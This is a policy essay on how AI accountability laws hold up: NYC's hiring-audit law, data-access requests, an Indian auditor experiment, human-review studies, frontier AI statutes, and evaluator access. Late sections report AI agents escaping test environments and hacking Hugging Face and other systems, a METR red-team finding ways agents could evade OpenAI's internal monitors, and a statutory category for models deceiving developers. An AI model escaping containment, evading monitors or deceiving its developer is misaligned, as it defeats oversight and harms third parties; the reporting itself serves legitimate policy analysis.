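In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received two complaints in that period. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs the bias audits the law requires and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

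The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and the posting of results. Nobody had fully investigated these 17. The 32 names came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were among the employers making the most visible effort. The figures don't cover employers that published nothing.

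Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the city no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the cases the state had identified.

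In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that his first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In an autumn speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools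 affect employees.

Better staffing should raise the risk for employers that ignore the audit law, but it doesn't change the definition that lets employers decide the law doesn't cover them. The text of the audit duty stayed almost the same under two mayors who enforced consumer law very differently, so its practical effect has depended much more on who runs the department than on what the council wrote.

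### What companies send to people who ask

An unanswered request is the individual-rights equivalent of a missing audit report. Researchers can measure unanswered requests more precisely, because a person who sends a request knows that the company received it and when the reply was due.

In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues asked all 543 data brokers registered in California for the data they held. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are mostly not their customers. More than 40% never answered, although California law requires a response. Many of those that replied asked for more personal details to confirm the requester's identity, including details they had not held before.

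European results are similar. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. In each round, between 19% and 26% of the makers could not be reached or did not reply, and the share that answered properly ranged from 15% to 53%. Compliance was better just after the GDPR took effect than at the end of the study. A legal change that alarms companies may improve their conduct only temporarily.

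Compliance looked better when regulators asked organisations about their own conduct. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board coordinated a survey by 32 authorities, to which 1,185 organisations responded. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance with access requests as average to high, and large organisations or those that received many requests did better than small ones. Organisations that answer a regulator's questionnaire know they are being assessed, whereas the app makers thought they were dealing with a customer. The undercover figures are therefore the better guide to what an applicant can expect, though app makers and data brokers may comply less well than banks or large employers.

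There is less evidence on requests for explanations. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) recruited customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask how the companies set premiums. The replies varied widely and often left out much of what the customers had asked for. Insurers could argue that a premium was not a solely automated decision, or that the details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria has since made the secrecy argument harder, so a repeat of the study might get better replies.

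### How many people ask, and what happens to complaints

Few people use their right to have a say in automated decisions. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 41% of respondents had heard of this right and about 8% said they had used it. The 8% figure is probably too high, since some people may have counted an ordinary complaint to a bank. By 2024, 72% of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR, but only 40% said they knew what it was.

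Health insurance in the United States has better data on how many people appeal a refusal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the refusals. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

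These refusals came from staff as well as software, and the people who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases. Of every 1,000 refused requests in Medicare Advantage, people appealed 117 and won about 96. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong only half as often, there were about 360 more mistakes among the other 883. On that assumption, review helped most people who appealed, but most of the people it could have helped didn't appeal.

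Doctors' involvement may explain much of the gap between the two schemes' appeal rates. A surgeon's office knows the procedure and wants to be paid, while a rejected job applicant has no one in that position acting for them.

People whose data requests go unanswered can complain to a data protection authority, but complaints seldom lead to fines. noyb, which brings many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, calculated from the authorities' statistics that an average of 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share was below 1% in France and the Netherlands. These figures leave out warnings, reprimands and orders, as well as cases where a company hands over the data once a regulator writes to it, which is what most complainants want. Even so, a company that ignores a single request has little reason to fear a fine.

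The British and Irish records look much the same. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received more than 42,000 data protection complaints in the year to March 2025, and access requests are regularly among the most common subjects. It issued only a handful of GDPR fines that year, mostly for data leaks. The Irish authority received about 11,000 new cases in 2024 and imposed €652 million in fines, nearly all of it on LinkedIn and Meta. Those fines may change how two very large companies treat millions of users, but they don't help someone whose former employer refuses to send her file.

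### An experiment on who pays the auditor

New York's audits may be weak because audits in general don't work, or because the employer chooses and pays the auditor and decides what to publish. Website searches can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports an experiment on a different kind of audit.

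Since the 1990s the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits the factory and measures its emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do under Local Law 144 and Sarbanes-Oxley, so an auditor who reported unfavorable results could expect to lose the client.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories to stay in the existing system and changed several audit rules at once for the rest. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so a factory could not choose its auditor or withhold payment. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the same chimneys and pipes without warning the auditors.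 In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

In the unchanged half of the sample, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements on repeat visits put the figure at 59%. Auditors often recorded values just under the legal limit. In the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than the dishonesty of particular auditors.

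In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, factories under the reformed system had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others, a modest difference that came mainly from cuts by the worst polluters. These factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors its general rule.

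Because the changes came as a package, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed, and a city that copied only the random assignment might see less improvement. The same researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, and *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections, assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than inspections of factories the regulator's staff had chosen. Making checks more honest and better targeted therefore helped more than adding checks.

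### How much carries over to AI audits

Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, so an honest reading could show a violation, and a regulator who could act on it. New York's law lacks both, so an honest bias audit there leads to a number on a web page. Paying the auditor from a central fund would probably make that number more accurate without giving the employer a stronger reason to fix the software, and it might lead more employers to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

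Repeat checks would be easier for software than for chimneys in one respect, because a second auditor could run the same calculation on the same records if the employer had to keep them. Deciding what to measure is harder, as the example of the median and the top 5% shows. Two honest auditors using different cut-offs could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should agree. The question of who selects and pays auditors also applies to outside evaluators at AI companies.

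One study shows AI companies responding to an accurate audit they had neither commissioned nor approved. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, naming the products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points. The products of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

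This is not a randomised trial, so IBM or Microsoft might have improved their products anyway, though the comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The auditors could test the products only because anyone could send photographs to the companies' services, whereas hiring software requires an employer's login. A compliance duty that gave outside researchers access to such software might achieve more than one that lets the employer hire the auditor.

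### Whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes

A right to human review depends on the reviewer's judgement, just as an audit duty depends on the auditor's honesty. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. He concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and can't reliably tell the two apart. He also argued that such policies do harm, because an agency can defend faulty software by pointing to the official who signs off on its results.

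Later experiments on hiring mostly support him. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates were equally qualified, and their names and memberships suggested their race. Without software, or with software that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When simulated software favoured one race, they chose that race up to 90% of the time. Some participants' choices shifted even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

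The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in 2025 with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow software that discriminated as software designed to be fair. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), gave 181 recruiters 44 CVs to assess with software of different quality. Recruiters with better software put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse software. If that holds generally, human review becomes a weaker safeguard as software improves, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them.

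Explaining a model's predictions doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from descriptions. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without software and 11 percentage points lower when they saw the predictions of a systematically biased model. Some also saw images highlighting the parts of an X-ray the model had used. In the biased cases the highlighted area was plainly irrelevant, but the images hardly improved accuracy. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the AI Act's oversight duty, that a trained employee with clear information about a system will recognise when it goes wrong.

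The evidence is less one-sided than these results suggest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority. That pattern did not appear in the last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they could not test this, and such alertness may fade.

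Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better. A right to human review should therefore help most with decisions that people make better than the AI does.

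### When a second look works

Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate with the help of a score that predicts the risk to the child. For some time, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for many calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the problem. These experienced workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas participants in most laboratory studies have little information beyond what the software uses.

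An applicant who asks for human review can supply that kind of information, for example by explaining that a two-year gap in her CV was parental leave or that the software misread the name of a foreign degree. This distinguishes a right to review from routine oversight, in which a recruiter looks at the score before anyone has objected. Nearly all the experiments test routine oversight, so they are strong evidence against relying on the AI Act's appointed overseer but only indirect evidence about what happens after a rejected person contests the decision.

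When and how reviewers see AI advice can also affect how much they rely on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These people relied less on wrong advice but also liked the system less. An employer who wants a quick process will be tempted to choose the design that reviewers prefer. Colorado's 2026 act forbids reviewers to default to the software's output. It could support a rule that they must read the application before seeing the score, if the attorney general writes one.

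### Comparing audits with review rights

The studies measure different things, and several of them can't answer the question that people most often use them to answer.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for New York audits | How many employers visibly comply, and how good their audits are | How many employers break the law, or whether hiring became fairer |
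| The Comptroller's audit | How well the city handled complaints and checked published audits | What employers without published audits are doing |
| Undercover data requests | How often companies answer | Whether an answer changes any decision |
| Appeal statistics in health insurance | How many people ask for review, and how often they win | How many people who didn't ask would have won |
| The Gujarat experiment | That changing auditors' incentives made reports more honest and cut pollution | Which of the changes mattered most, or whether they would work for software |
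| Experiments on human reviewers | Whether people notice faulty advice in a set task | How well a reviewer treats someone who has objected and given new facts |

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year. If 1% of them ask for human review and reviewers correct 80% of those rejections, as insurers did for appeals in Medicare Advantage, the right to review corrects eight errors. An audit that led the employer to cut its errors by a tenth would prevent 100. For the right to correct as many, 12.5% of the wrongly rejected applicants would have to ask for review. That is slightly more than the share of refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, where doctors help with appeals.

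The audit does more good than the review right only if the employer acts on it. Under Local Law 144, the employer may decide that it needs no audit, may use other companies' data, and may leave the software unchanged whatever the result. The saving may then be close to zero, which is less than the eight decisions corrected through review. So far, the New York audits have mainly been useful to researchers, who have had 116 of them to critique. As companies and public authorities now apply these measures, a review right probably does a little good for a few people, while a New York-style bias audit has no demonstrated effect on who gets hired.

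With better design, the order probably reverses, and audits help more than human review. The Gujarat trial measured pollution itself, and changing a few hundred auditing contracts reduced it for everyone living near the factories, including people who had never heard of the audits. Reviewers can also do better when they have independent information and must make their own judgment before seeing the system's output. But better review doesn't help applicants who don't ask for it, so the benefit stays small unless the law makes review automatic for some decisions, which would make it a compliance duty.

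The better audit is also easier to undo. In Gujarat it needed a central fund, a list of auditors from which the researchers could draw, and engineers to repeat the measurements. A government can cut the budget for any of these without changing the law's text, and New York's experience shows how far enforcement can fall under an unchanged law. A review right needs less from the state because the company does the work when a person asks. Its weak point is the quality of that work, which an auditor could help check. The law could require an employer to have an outsider secretly add 50 strong applications with wrongly low scores to its reviewers' pile, and to report how many the reviewers rescued. This would apply Gujarat's repeat measurements to the reviewers and show whether the people the law puts in charge of the software are reading the applications at all.

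## Safety obligations on frontier developers so far

Laws on frontier developers address disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than decisions about individuals. They consist almost entirely of compliance duties that public authorities enforce. Only the developers' own employees gained new individual rights. Some developers have also voluntarily admitted outside evaluators, but no law obliges them to continue. The table applies the four tests of durability to each obligation as of early December 2026.

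| Obligation | Text | Start date | Enforcement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025): duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Narrowed as a bill, still in force | Kept: 1 January 2026 | No known penalty | Hard to tell, since the largest developers already published frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025): similar duties | Rewritten before it began | Moved from March 2026 to 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible | Too early |
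| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026): similar duties and a yearly independent audit | New | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Not yet possible | Too early |
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | Largely intact | Kept: 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | First investigations reportedly planned | Most leading developers signed a code of practice |
| SB 53: employees' right to sue over retaliation | Lost contractors as a bill | Kept: 1 January 2026 | No known lawsuit | Unknown |
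| Voluntary access for evaluators | Set by agreement | None | None | OpenAI widened its monitoring after an outside test |

### What California dropped between 2024 and 2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so it never took effect. In 2025 Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, and the table shows how much stricter it was.

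| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Required, by an outside auditor | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the whole model down | None |
| Release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety framework | Written before training, published with redactions | Published, with redactions |
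| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek them | Act provides only for penalties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |

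Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53 takes the same approach, keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserving the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His stated reason for the veto therefore explains little about why SB 53 left out other parts of SB 1047.

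Industry opposition explains more. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" after the committee had approved an earlier version by ten votes to none. The earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, protected contractors who reported dangers and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed all of these provisions and told a state department to recommend new definitions to them each year. Removing the attorney general's power could protect the duties, since an agency can use such a power to shrink them, as the SEC did with the auditor's check. But AI training methods change quickly, and a threshold that only legislators can move will probably become outdated.

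The cut in penalties from SB 1047 to SB 53 is largest for the biggest developers. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends $1 billion on the computation to train a model. Under SB 1047 it could have owed up to $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a later one, but only in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of the company's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act the same company could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million.

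One advantage of SB 53 over its predecessor is that the attorney general can seek penalties without waiting for harm. A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a framework, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

### A standard that the developer writes itself

The main duty in SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer measures and addresses dangerous capabilities, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and handles risks from its own internal use. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Because a developer can owe a penalty for falling short of a stricter framework, a cautious lawyer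 has a reason to promise less.

The developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the revised version and its justification within 30 days of a material change. In April 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to explain this change publicly but would not have prevented it. Developers can therefore reduce what the legal duty requires of them without any lobbying, while the text of the law stays the same.

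A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard such a duty is to enforce. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework, which it had written itself, did not require them in that case and that the wording was ambiguous.

The effect on developers' conduct is also difficult to measure. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and it passed the law partly because their reporting was inconsistent. Making an existing practice mandatory changes little for those companies, which probably helped SB 53 pass. The duty would matter more if a developer wanted to stop publishing, because it would be harder to drop than a voluntary practice.

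### Audits in California and Illinois

In September 2026 California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers.

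Press reports differ on how much this changes. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for organisations that can assess AI models. This fits the details better than the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which suggests that companies must now have audits. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and SB 53 doesn't require one. A frontier developer in California can therefore hire a designated verifier but doesn't have to.

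As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Xinhua's account of the signed law includes no such defence. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create separate Californian standards. OpenAI had little to lose from rules on auditors it does not have to hire. The registry may still matter later, because registered auditors will have a financial interest in a law that requires their services.

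The Illinois act signed on 6 July 2026 goes further than its Californian and New York counterparts by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor must judge from 2028 whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That version lets the auditor read unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends a copy of it to the attorney general.

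The Senate's text bans payment that depends on the audit's result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. The same arrangement produced false readings in Gujarat. The auditor also cannot hold a developer to a stricter standard than the one in the developer's own framework.

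Two other provisions should help the duty last. Large developers must pay the state's costs of administering the act, so a budget cut is less likely to disable it. The state agency may let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois act only if that rule requires comparable independent audits. Congress could still preempt the act.

### New York rewrote its law before it began

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the amending bill as S.8828 and notes that California, New York and Illinois now use the same basic template.

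| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Spent over $100 million on training computation | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the law addresses | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
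| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

New York and California both dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models, which in California had been part of SB 1047, and both cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both kept the duties to publish and report. Developers seem to have been willing to accept disclosure duties, while legislators gave up the provisions that could stop a product or cost a large company serious money.

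Some of the changes strengthened the act. When New York copied most of California's text, it lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and kept its own 72-hour deadline. Illinois then adopted the 72-hour deadline and added audits. The obligations have therefore become somewhat stricter from one state to the next, although each state weakened its own first proposal.

The RAISE Act's start date was delayed by more than nine months, which counts against it, but the state has used that time to prepare. Its new AI oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, had hired its first full-time employee by September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened a registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New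 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). New York City had no comparable team ready when its bias audit law began.

Outsiders will find it hard to check this enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California and Illinois have the same exemption. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use. But the New York State Comptroller could expose the city's lax enforcement of the bias audit law largely because the audits were public, whereas outside researchers cannot count the frontier developers' reports that an agency shelves.

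### Why the EU's general-purpose duties kept their dates

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

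A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025 and drafted by independent experts for the Commission, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that follow its safety chapter adopt a framework much like California's, usually use outside evaluators, and report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

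More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause of both the general-purpose and the high-risk duties. The Commission refused to pause either. Four months later it proposed to delay the high-risk duties but not the general-purpose ones.

Timing is the simplest explanation. The general-purpose duties already applied when the Commission wrote its proposal, and companies had signed the code and done some of the compliance work. The EU's cuts to sustainability reporting fit the same pattern, since they fell mostly on companies that had not yet started reporting.

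Late guidance cannot fully explain the delay to the high-risk duties, because the code was late too. The experts drafting it missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished about three weeks before the duties it covers began. The high-risk duties were delayed partly because the Commission had handed their standards to private standards bodies whose members set the pace, whereas it ran the drafting of the code itself and could insist on an end date.

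The number and location of the companies probably mattered as well. The duties on systemic-risk models bind a small group of mostly American developers. The high-risk duties would reach employers, banks and machine makers in every member state, and their national governments can speak for them in the Council. The Commission also enforces the general-purpose duties itself, so postponing them would have meant postponing its own powers. Each of these explanations fits the outcome, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

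The EU kept the date but eased companies into the duties. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them between August 2025 and August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Easing companies in may be a better way to handle an industry's complaints than postponing the date.

### California sued OpenAI under older laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control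 of agents during tests, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A company spokesman said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first, which dates from the 1930s, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, which dates from 1872, covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on SB 53, although the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

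SB 53 fits the incident poorly. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in reached neither level. The final category, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, might apply. But it excludes behaviour during an evaluation meant to elicit it and requires evidence of materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could dispute both points. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, limiting some incident categories to those that cause actual harm was a concession to opponents.

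The older laws also offer better remedies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can order a company to change its practices. SB 1047 would have allowed such orders, but SB 53 does not. Bonta is asking for one, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people.

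The penalties are harder to compare. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. At 200 violations each, their combined penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total could be far higher because courts have some discretion in counting violations and can base the count on how many people a misleading statement reached.

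Florida brought a similar case in June 2026, also without relying on a frontier statute. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT under its consumer protection statute and the law of negligence, product liability and nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

General laws like these are hard for one industry to weaken because many other people rely on them. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, public enforcement lasted better than the private right to sue. Private plaintiffs once used the law freely, even without any loss of their own. In 2004, after complaints about abusive suits against small businesses, voters passed Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who had lost money or property but left the attorney general's powers under the law in place.

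The drawback of old, broad laws is their uncertain reach. California courts ordered paint companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes as a public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021 and overturned a $465 million judgment. Laws against "unfair" practices also don't specify how a developer should isolate a test environment. SB 53 at least requires the developer to write down its precautions beforehand, and the attorney general can use that document as evidence if the company made false statements to the public.

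### The Commission's planned investigations

The EU may provide the first test of a statute written for frontier models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies have a serious legal argument that the incidents fall outside the Commission's authority, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers took this view. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Article 2 also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent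 that attacks another company's servers is acting in the real world, although its developer never meant to test it there.

If the companies win this argument, the EU's duties would not cover some of the most dangerous periods in a model's development, when the developer is testing abilities it has not yet restricted. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess risks from internal use and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. Before the bill passed, legislators changed it so that these assessments would not be public.

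### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

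These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text first.

Outside access can also reveal faults that a published framework would not. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report on its three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The testers found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now says it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The test may not have been the only cause of this change, but no statutory duty has yet produced one as specific.

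Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two arrangements differ on every point that affects durability.

| | Bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | The company's consent |
| Who pays | The regulator, usually from fees it charges banks | METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits |
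| Who can redact | The regulator controls its findings | The company, within agreed limits |
| Who can end it | The legislature or the regulator | Either side, subject to the terms they agreed |
| Consequence of a bad finding | The regulator can order changes | Publicity |

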